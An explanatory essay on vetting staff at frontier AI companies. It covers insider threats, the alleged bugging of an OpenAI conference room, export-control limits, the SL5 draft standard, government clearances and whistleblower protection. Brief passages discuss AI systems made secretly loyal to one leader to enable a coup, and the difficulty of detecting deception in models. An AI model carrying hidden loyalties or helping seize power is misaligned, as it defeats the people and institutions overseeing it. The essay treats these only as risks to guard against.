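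Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, has openly political aims for its model, Grok, which Musk promotes as an alternative to "woke" rivals. In 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI told the people who rate Grok's answers, in training documents, to watch for "woke ideology". These instructions were about how to rate answers, and it is much less clear whether xAI or any other frontier company screens engineers for their own politics. But people who object to such instructions will tend to leave or not apply, so a company can end up with politically like-minded staff even if it doesn't screen for politics.

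### Hiring from the intelligence agencies

Security departments are growing quickly. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. The counts are estimates, because firms like Revelio infer people's jobs largely from online profiles and job advertisements. Many of the recruits probably track outside hackers rather than colleagues.

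According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, citing a person familiar with the company's plans. Anthropic told the newspaper that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. That statement is too general to show whether the vetting covers beliefs.

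In the securities filing for its share listing, Anthropic told investors that people had tried to get jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. North Korea has placed many remote IT workers in Western companies this way. A careful identity check can catch such applicants without assessing their values. Anthropic also warned that competitors and state-backed actors could put pressure on staff after they join, which no check at hiring can prevent.

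OpenAI employees who work on classified government projects go through full government vetting, which includes the guideline on allegiance. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Personnel Security Specialist* describes a team that obtains these employees' clearances, keeps their records in government systems and helps them report the events they have to disclose. The advertisement also mentions background checks for job applicants generally and promises to consider people with criminal records as local laws require.

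Clearance at OpenAI depends on whether someone does classified work, which is a poor guide to how much harm they could do. An engineer who can copy model weights but doesn't work on government contracts may have passed only an ordinary background check, while a colleague who sets up a chatbot for a defence agency may hold a Top Secret clearance.

Companies' published safety frameworks concentrate on securing model weights and say much less about the people who handle them. When Anthropic first applied its stronger "ASL-3" security standard to a model, in May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covered. A 2025 California law requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company, but lets them choose the method. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific, and its security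 measures include background checks on employees and contractors who could access unreleased weights. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed at least the code's safety and security chapter. Background checks mostly cover conduct, and the code doesn't ask companies to examine beliefs.

Companies also restrict who can enter parts of their buildings. Constantin relays reports that OpenAI has separate private and public meeting rooms with different access rules. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

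Chief executives are harder to exclude. Jensen Huang lost his position as head of the chip maker Nvidia in November 2026, after he admitted an affair with a woman whom US officials believe Chinese intelligence had recruited. China denies any espionage, and Nvidia's board doesn't think company secrets got out. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that an executive may be too attached to listen by the time a security professional raises concerns. He recommended giving other people a way to intervene.

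### The recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an encrypted audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), cameras had shown him near the room on several dates before the discovery, although he was not authorized to take part in meetings there.

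Prosecutors charged the former OpenAI engineer with one count of secretly intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and he pleaded not guilty. They have not charged him with espionage, stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered foreign agent. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI found no proof that he took source code or customer data.

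The Saudi connection has come up mainly in arguments over bail. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover the engineer's whole bond, and Magistrate Judge Alex Tse compared the offer to a blank check. Prosecutors alleged that the engineer had planned to fly to Riyadh with his family on one-way tickets on 12 October. Tse found a "significant" risk that he would fail to appear and ordered him held, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

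On 24 November Tse changed his mind and released Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors objected that this presumed their investigation was over (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). The day after the ruling, they asked the court to put him back in custody. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a hearing on that request was set for 3 December. Alfozan's trial is due to start on 20 January 2027.

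Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025. The table uses the allegations as prosecutors have made them and shows which facts a check at that point could have found. The messages come from a court filing summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). The searches on OpenAI's own system come from another filing, described in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Alfozan's LinkedIn profile lists his earlier employer, according to Combs's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

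| Fact or allegation | When | Could a check before hiring have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi nationality | Before he joined | Yes |
| Earlier job at Meta | Before he joined | Yes, and it would probably have reassured OpenAI |
| Frequent WhatsApp messages with a Saudi royal, who was recruiting him for an AI venture | Throughout 2025 and 2026 | Only the earliest, and only if he mentioned them |
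| Reply of "100" to a message that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did | May 2026 | No |
| Use of an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia | After he joined | No, but OpenAI could have monitored it |
| Questions to a chatbot, on his wife's account, about building and encrypting a recorder | Date not public | Very unlikely |
| Visits to the area around the conference room | After he joined | No, but cameras recorded them |

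The only things a routine check would certainly have found are his nationality and employment history, neither of which is a value. OpenAI could have asked him about contacts with foreign officials, as the US government asks applicants for security clearances. A truthful answer would have let OpenAI set conditions, such as requiring him to report any further approach, and a lie would have given it a clear reason to dismiss him later. But rich employers often try to recruit AI engineers, so a job offer from a prince is weaker evidence than it sounds. There may also have been no foreign government involvement to find.

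OpenAI found a recorder because someone looked behind a television. A locked room might have kept it out. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report that researchers similarly called for tighter controls on what information employees can see.

OpenAI's staff had apparently been asking for such controls for years. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters, in a story carried by AsiaOne, that most of OpenAI's code sat in a single repository, so anyone with access to it could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their work. The repository's size and complexity used to protect it somewhat, but an AI agent can now search it. OpenAI replied that it keeps model weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls. One of the sources said a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production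 engineers to security infrastructure in August, before anybody found the recorder. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, a company may be tempted to screen people more strictly instead, because that doesn't slow down the engineers it already has.

### Washington offers help, then sends a letter

In early June 2026 the US government offered to help AI companies vet their staff. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced models. According to Just Security, the forms of help listed in the memorandum include "assisting with personnel vetting". The government could provide information that companies can't get themselves, since only an intelligence agency is likely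 to know that an applicant's contact at a trade ministry is really a spy. But this information helps only if officials act on it, and MI5 cleared Klaus Fuchs despite having had a report of his communism on file for years.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also cut off its own foreign employees' access to them. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation, but only for those two models, and it could impose the same restriction on any company's next model.

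The letter revived industry fears of a wider crackdown. According to Just Security, The Information reported that administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign staff at US companies from frontier models altogether. Industry objections reportedly kept the idea out of an executive order in June. That account relies on what people told one publication about private discussions. The Commerce letter is firmer evidence, because it had much the same effect at one company for 18 days.

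The legal basis for such restrictions is a US export rule that treats showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as exporting it to their home country. Defence and semiconductor companies have worked with this rule for decades, using written plans that specify who may see what. Frontier models complicate those plans because they can produce controlled information on request, for example during a test of whether a model can help design a weapon, so an employer can't always know beforehand what the person running the test will see.

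Governments vet their own AI staff more conventionally. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models before release, puts recruits through the ordinary civil service security checks.

### Why nationality is a proxy

A passport records where someone was born or naturalised, or who their parents were, not what they believe or whom they would betray. The export rules don't treat permanent residents as foreign persons, so under the June letter, an engineer could have started using a forbidden model once she got her green card, even though her loyalties hadn't changed. An American with a grudge against Anthropic would have kept his access.

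Excluding all foreigners would be an unworkable way to screen staff. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to Just Security. Many of them are now American citizens, so the share of foreign nationals is lower, but the figure suggests how much talent a company would risk losing.

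A ban on one rival country's nationals would do slightly worse than the values test, even on generous assumptions. Suppose 300 of the imaginary company's 3,000 employees hold that country's passport, and two of the three harmful people are among them. Those 300 would then be 18 times as likely to be harmful as their colleagues. Excluding them all would still remove 149 sound people for each harmful one, compared with 125 for the values test. A foreign service could also easily get round the ban by recruiting an American; Aldrich Ames and Ana Montes were both US citizens.

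A company worried that a foreign state could pressure staff through their relatives should ask about ties directly, because nationality is an imperfect guide to that risk. Defenders of nationality rules can point to such pressure and to a 2017 Chinese law that requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work. But the Chinese authorities can also put pressure on the parents of someone who became an American ten years ago, and they have much less hold over a Chinese citizen whose whole family has emigrated.

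US arms export regulations already let certain foreign companies give employees access to technical data after screening them for "substantive contacts" with particular countries. These include regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial connections. Just Security recommends that contacts and conduct decide most cases at AI companies too. This test can still end up screening people by nationality, since a weekly phone call to a mother in Shanghai counts as continuing contact with a Chinese national. A fair reviewer would give the same scrutiny to an American-born colleague with a business partner in Shanghai.

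The law lets companies share some controlled technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but it has no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. The government's policy is to refuse licences for them under the arms export rules. An AI company may therefore have to keep a Chinese employee away from certain weapons tests, however much it trusts them.

People can also leave a company because they disagree with its stated views, even if it excludes nobody. The physicist Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and wrote that his disagreement with what he saw as Anthropic's anti-China statements made up about 40% of his reason for leaving. He thought most of his colleagues at Anthropic probably disagreed with the statements too.

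### China keeps its researchers at home

China protects its AI secrets partly by limiting where researchers can travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information or be detained there as a bargaining chip. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that the AI company DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that China had stopped two founders of Manus, an AI company that Meta had agreed to buy, from leaving the country. All three reports relied largely on unnamed sources.

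These travel limits have some security value, because foreign intelligence services find it harder to approach someone who never goes abroad. They apply to staff regardless of loyalty, so nobody has to assess it. But a researcher who stays in China can still send files out, and a talented student who expects to lose her passport has a reason to start her career abroad. The United States kept Qian Xuesen from leaving for similar reasons, but he eventually went to China anyway.

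## Proposals for screening frontier AI staff, compared

Most proposals for better vetting at AI companies base scrutiny on access, with employers checking people more closely when their jobs would let them do more harm. The proposals differ on who should do the checks and how closely they should examine people's beliefs.

### Five levels of sensitivity

RAND defines five levels of security for AI systems. At the highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), a company could plausibly stop the most important operations of the most capable states. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) compare such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They wrote this preliminary draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies and government.

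Under the draft, a company assigns every post one of five sensitivity levels based on its access to protected models and critical systems, from level 1 for ordinary office access to level 5 for custodians of model weights. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form that applicants for government clearances use to list their relatives, travel, debts and other details. From level 3, staff must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From level 4, they must notify the company when they travel, and at level 5 some restrictions continue after they leave the company. At levels 4 and 5, interviewers question the person and their referees about character and reliability, which is the closest the draft comes to value-based vetting. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5.

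The draft also limits what a custodian can do. Only people at level 5 may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Two people must approve any sensitive operation on the weights. A physical cap on how much data can leave the weight servers should prevent theft even if everything else fails.

The plan's great strength is that a spy who fools the interviewer would still need an accomplice and a way around the data cap. Thiergart and colleagues say two-person approval is especially important because private vetting works poorly against sophisticated adversaries. The first open question they list is whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later draft of one control, calls vetting at the highest levels "an active area of research" and rates a government partnership as the strongest option.

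A company's copy of the SF-86 is much weaker than the real form, because lying on it mostly just risks the job, whereas lying on the real one is a federal crime. The company also can't compare the answers with intelligence files. Giving the form to everybody is hard to defend too, because a cook at level 1 would have to disclose her private life for a job in which she could do very little harm. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen foreign nationals to an equivalent standard, or whether privacy law in California and Illinois allows the monitoring they want. Both questions matter a great deal to San Francisco companies that hire from all over the world.

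Rescreening is too infrequent to reliably prevent theft by a custodian who becomes disloyal. If the change happens at a random time, the next review is six and a half months away on average, and copying a file takes much less time than that.

### What a government could add

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, describe three ways the US government could vet AI staff:

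- It could give full clearances to people in sensitive roles, even if they do no government work. Only US citizens would qualify.
- It could investigate selected risks, such as links to foreign intelligence, and leave the decision to the company. This could cover foreign nationals, but the investigating agency would need new legal powers.
- It could compare names with security databases and tell the company only whether each person passed.

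Governments hold information that no company can buy. Ordinary commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past jobs, according to *AI Security Priorities*. Database checks also have a precedent in the chemical industry, where high-risk plants had to screen staff against a terrorism watchlist until Congress let the programme lapse in 2023. The programme identified at least ten people with suspected terrorist links who had sought access. Suspected links don't prove that anyone was planning an attack, but this is a better result than Truman's loyalty boards produced.

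The simplest check may also be the least fair, because Mitch and colleagues warn that incomplete or outdated records can produce false positives, and a person who learns only that they failed can't point out the mistake. They add that checks aimed at terrorism and espionage may miss people who are careless or greedy. Full clearances involve more scrutiny and a formal process, but they also involve long waits and may exclude people for political reasons, which courts may not correct.

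Experts seem only moderately enthusiastic about screening staff. *AI Security Priorities*, by leaders from industry, government and civil society, ranks enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and leaves them out of its ten most important priorities. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives personnel security a larger role, making it one of the main parts of a proposed national programme.

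The proposal in Just Security needs less from the government. It builds on technology control plans, the written access plans that companies handling export-controlled technology already use. Most foreign employees would face only checks of their immigration status and official lists. Those who use unreleased models or run tests on biological or cyber weapons would also answer questions about travel, business ties and contacts abroad. The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting. The company would also log the models' prompts and outputs.

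This approach is easier to defend than a values interview because nearly every ground for refusal is a fact that can be dated. An employee can show, for example, that a business tie ended in 2022. But control plans exist to satisfy export law, so they cover foreign employees and would miss an American spy. A company could correct this by asking every custodian the same questions, though these would not have identified Theodore Hall, who had no contact with the Soviets until he sought them out.

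A planted agent is even harder to find, and against this threat RAND's work on protecting research secrets relies more on limiting what each person knows than on vetting. Its main defence is compartments, which keep any one person from learning all the important methods. It calls for cleared staff only at the highest of its five security levels, and describes even that defence as "still imperfect".

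### Watching for trouble and testing for cruelty

A nuclear-style reliability programme, with continuing checks on health and behaviour, would suit an AI company's custodians better than its whole workforce. At the removal rates long typical of the US nuclear programme, a company with 100 custodians would remove three to five of them a year, and perhaps none of those removed would be disloyal.

Such a programme continues after hiring, which is when most known insiders turned. It also treats removal as a precaution, so a manager can act on modest evidence without calling anyone a traitor. But people hide problems that could get them removed, as soldiers and pilots do. US disability law also allows medical examinations of existing employees only when the examinations are job-related and necessary, which is easy to show for a technician who handles warheads but harder for a custodian who can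 do nothing without a second person's approval.

An AI company would do well to copy the reporting and the transfers on full pay, but leave out most of the medical checks. RAND also lists compulsory holidays and rotation of duties, which are useful because they give a stand-in the chance to notice something odd. Banks have long used compulsory holidays to uncover fraud, and they can do so without judging anyone's health or beliefs.

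Another proposal is to screen for dark personality traits. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, point out that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits took part in some of the worst catastrophes on record. They worry that such people could gain control of advanced technology, and propose developing tests that nobody can manipulate, for use on heads of government and chief executives, among others. *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence* extends the idea to staff at AI laboratories, with tests at hiring, before promotion or during reviews. An employer could use the scores to inform its decision or reject everyone above a cutoff.

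Screening for traits such as psychopathy makes most sense for leaders, because they can do the most damage and such traits may be more common among them. In 2010 Paul Babiak and colleagues found that about 4% of 203 managers and executives scored above the usual threshold for psychopathy, well above most estimates for the general population. Their employers had chosen them for management training, so the sample was not random. Even among those who scored above the threshold, most will never try to seize power.

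Nobody has produced a measure of malevolence that is both hard to manipulate and ready for use in hiring. The polygraph shows that people can beat a test that seems impossible to fake. Existing psychopathy scales give weight to impulsiveness, so they may miss patient malevolent people, who could do more harm. They would probably also miss spies like Montes, who acted from conviction.

A cheaper substitute is to ask the candidate's former subordinates how they were treated, since ten years of decent treatment is hard to fake. This would mostly vet the candidate's conduct, and the candidate could answer a specific complaint.

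### Hiring people who care about safety

A company that hires for commitment to safety looks for staff who would do the right thing when no one is watching. In 1979, the management scholar William Ouchi argued more generally that an employer can control work by watching how people do it or by measuring what they produce, and that if it can do neither well, it has to rely on people who share its aims. His example was a research laboratory.

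Let b be what an employee gains by cutting a corner, m the chance that somebody notices, F the penalty, and v how much bad work would trouble the employee's conscience. The employee cuts the corner when

$$b > mF + v$$

Suppose b is 10 and F is 20. If the chance of detection is 90%, the expected penalty is 18, and even an indifferent employee does the work properly. If the chance is 5%, the expected penalty is 1, and only people with v of at least 9 do the work properly.

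In safety research, a careful test for deception in a model and a cursory one can both find nothing, and a manager may struggle to tell them apart. This gives AI companies a reason to want safety researchers who care about getting the right answer. Critics of culture interviews tend to overlook this.

The same reasoning is much weaker for theft. Software can log the copying of model weights and a second person can block it, so the company can raise m directly. Shared values therefore help least against theft, the harm companies most often cite when they tighten security. Sabotage falls in between, because a reviewer can read a code change but may not understand what it does.

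It is hard in practice to find out what applicants value, because they can rehearse a speech about safety. Past work is better evidence. A researcher who has published a failed result, or corrected an error nobody else had found, has already accepted a small disadvantage to be honest. Selecting for one shared conviction is also risky, because the whole workforce may turn against the company at once.

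### Who screens the chief executive?

An executive who directs training can do more harm than any custodian and usually controls the people who run the screening. The SL5 draft doesn't solve this, because it rates a position's sensitivity by access. A chief executive who never enters the protected rooms could be rated low while deciding what the company trains. The chief security officer or site manager who accredits the buildings would normally answer to that chief executive. Thiergart and colleagues themselves question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

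Forethought's "AI-Enabled Coups" explains why vetting matters more than it used to. Someone seizing power has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them might refuse. AI systems loyal to one leader could replace them. Until then, the leader still needs engineers to build those systems and other staff to ignore what they are doing. The paper's remedies are mostly limits on power that work whether or not anyone has judged the leader's character correctly, such as auditing models for secret loyalties and sharing access to the strongest capabilities among several parties.

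A board can in principle judge an executive's character, but it may be unable to enforce its judgement. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but the staff forced it to take him back. A law firm's review later concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. Meta's board has even less power, because Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes.

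Of these proposals, only government clearance already covers leaders. A company can hold classified material only if its senior manager has a personal clearance at the same level. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that SpaceX's lawyers had advised against seeking higher clearances for Elon Musk because he would have to answer questions about drug use and foreign contacts. If that report is right, outside screening kept a founder away from some of his own company's secrets, though it would not have stopped him from directing the rest of the company's work.

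Relying on the government is also risky, because heads of state might also use AI to seize power. A president who could decide which executives may run an AI company would have a lot of power over all of them. A regulator with fixed criteria and an independent appeals process, like Britain's for bank executives, would be safer. Mitch and colleagues outline a federal agency that could audit and inspect high-risk developers and suspend their operations. Congress could also have this agency approve executives.

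Outsiders can also check what leaders are able to do. Delaney and colleagues want companies to tell regulators, in confidence, how many people have each kind of access, including access to versions of a model without the usual safety filters. A regulator could then ask why a chief executive had such access.

### Staff who refuse

Suppose an executive needs ten employees to carry out an unlawful order, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If screening for loyalty has halved each person's chance to 5%, the overall chance falls to about 40%. If each person's chance is 1%, the overall chance is below 10%. It would be lower still if the executive could choose the ten employees.

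Nobody has measured whether loyalty screening discourages staff at an AI company from raising concerns, but one account suggests how it could. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had sent the board a memo criticising the company's security. He later said that before his dismissal in 2024, a company lawyer asked about his views on AI and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. OpenAI said that his security concerns were not why he left, and accused him of leaking information, which he disputes. Whatever the reason for his dismissal, a colleague who heard about that conversation would hesitate to write to the board.

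The effect depends on what the company screens for. People who put the law or public safety above their employer may be more likely to refuse, so an interview that favoured them could raise the 10%. Anthropic's reported question about giving up valuable shares somewhat favours such people, but it tests whether applicants would accept a sacrifice management had chosen rather than whether they would defy management.

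Employers and legislatures can also raise that probability by protecting whistleblowers, and the evidence for this is better than for any values test. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies and reported in 2010 that employees had exposed 17% of them, more than auditors or the securities regulator. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed. In health care, where people who report fraud against the government can claim a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of cases, compared with 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that rules and rewards affect who speaks up.

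Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign. The company dropped the practice after it became public. California's 2025 law on frontier AI forbids retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The law covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents, so other employees have to rely on more general laws.

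Security specialists see whistleblower protection as compatible with secrecy. RAND puts it at the second of its five security levels, before the screening of new hires, among measures that often cost little for the security they bring. Mitch and colleagues list it as one way for a regulator to check whether companies comply. It helps only if an honest person knows what is going on, so it won't catch a thief who works alone. Staff also need someone they can lawfully report to who is cleared to read secret material. Otherwise, a worried employee may go to a journalist, as Edward Snowden did.

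### Three posts, six proposals

The table compares the proposals as they would probably work at a frontier AI company.

| Proposal | What it judges | Evidence | Ease of faking | Cost of an error | Right of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 sensitivity levels | Conduct, ties and vulnerabilities; character at the top two levels | Little for the vetting; a strong case for the two-person rule | Easy in interviews, harder on a form that someone checks | Loss of a post or of access | None in the draft's personnel rules |
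| Government clearance or check | Conduct, ties and vulnerabilities; allegiance for a full clearance | Finds some problems sooner; effect on betrayal unknown | Hard where records exist | Possible exclusion from many employers | Hearings for most clearances, little help from courts; unclear for pass-or-fail checks |
| Contacts and conduct in control plans | Ties and conduct | Decades of use, no measured effect | Hard for recorded travel, easier for private contacts | Narrower duties | The employee can dispute each fact |
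| Reliability programme | Fitness and behaviour | Removes many people with common problems; effect on sabotage unknown | Easy to stay silent, hard to pass a drug test | Small, if pay continues | A hearing, if the company copies the Department of Energy |
| Dark-trait tests | Character | Some link with everyday misconduct, none shown with catastrophe | Easy on a questionnaire | A lasting stigma | Little to dispute in a score |
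| Hiring for commitment to safety | Beliefs and motives | Predicts staying in the job slightly; little on honesty | Easy | Loss of the job, and a like-minded workforce | Usually none |

An ordinary researcher reads code, runs experiments and knows some secrets, but shouldn't be able to copy the weights. Suppose the imaginary company has 2,890 employees in jobs like this or less sensitive ones, plus 100 custodians and ten executives. Its values test would wrongly flag about 290 of the 2,890 to catch two or three harmful people, most of whom could do only limited damage alone. Code review and compartmentalized access would reduce the same harm without excluding anyone. Few beliefs are relevant enough to the work to justify rejecting an applicant. Safety research is the exception, because an interviewer there can fairly ask what an applicant did when a result was unwelcome. For everyone else,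 it would be enough to check their identity and record, require them to report approaches from foreign officials, and give them a safe way to raise concerns.

More intrusive vetting is justified for a custodian of model weights. Spies will seek these posts, so suppose one candidate in 100 is harmful instead of one in 1,000. The same test would then flag 12 sound people for each harmful one. A two-person rule that stopped nine thefts in ten would raise the break-even ratio back to about 125. But a sound candidate who was wrongly flagged would lose a particular post rather than a career, and a correct flag would prevent the loss of the company's most valuable asset. Screening could be worthwhile here if the test worked as well as the example assumes, but no known values test does.

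The company should focus its vetting on contacts, finances and past breaches of security rules, and ask every candidate directly whether they would ever release weights without permission. It could keep SL5's character interview as a reason to investigate a candidate further, but not as grounds for rejection. A rejected candidate should get the reasons, an independent review and other work at the same pay. With those protections, the vetting is defensible, and how well it works would depend mainly on the two-person rule and the cap on outgoing data.

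Statistics are little help in screening executives who can direct training. A test that wrongly flags 10% of people would flag one of the ten executives on average, and a boardroom rival could use the result against that person, much as Lewis Strauss used Oppenheimer's file against him. Intrusive questions are easier to justify at this level, though, because the job carries so much power and nobody has to take it. An outside body could require executives to disclose their finances and foreign contacts, and could interview people who have worked under them. It would be more effective to require a second person's approval before any executive can change a model's training goals, remove its safeguards or dismiss its auditors. The company would need to give that role to somebody the chief executive can't fire.
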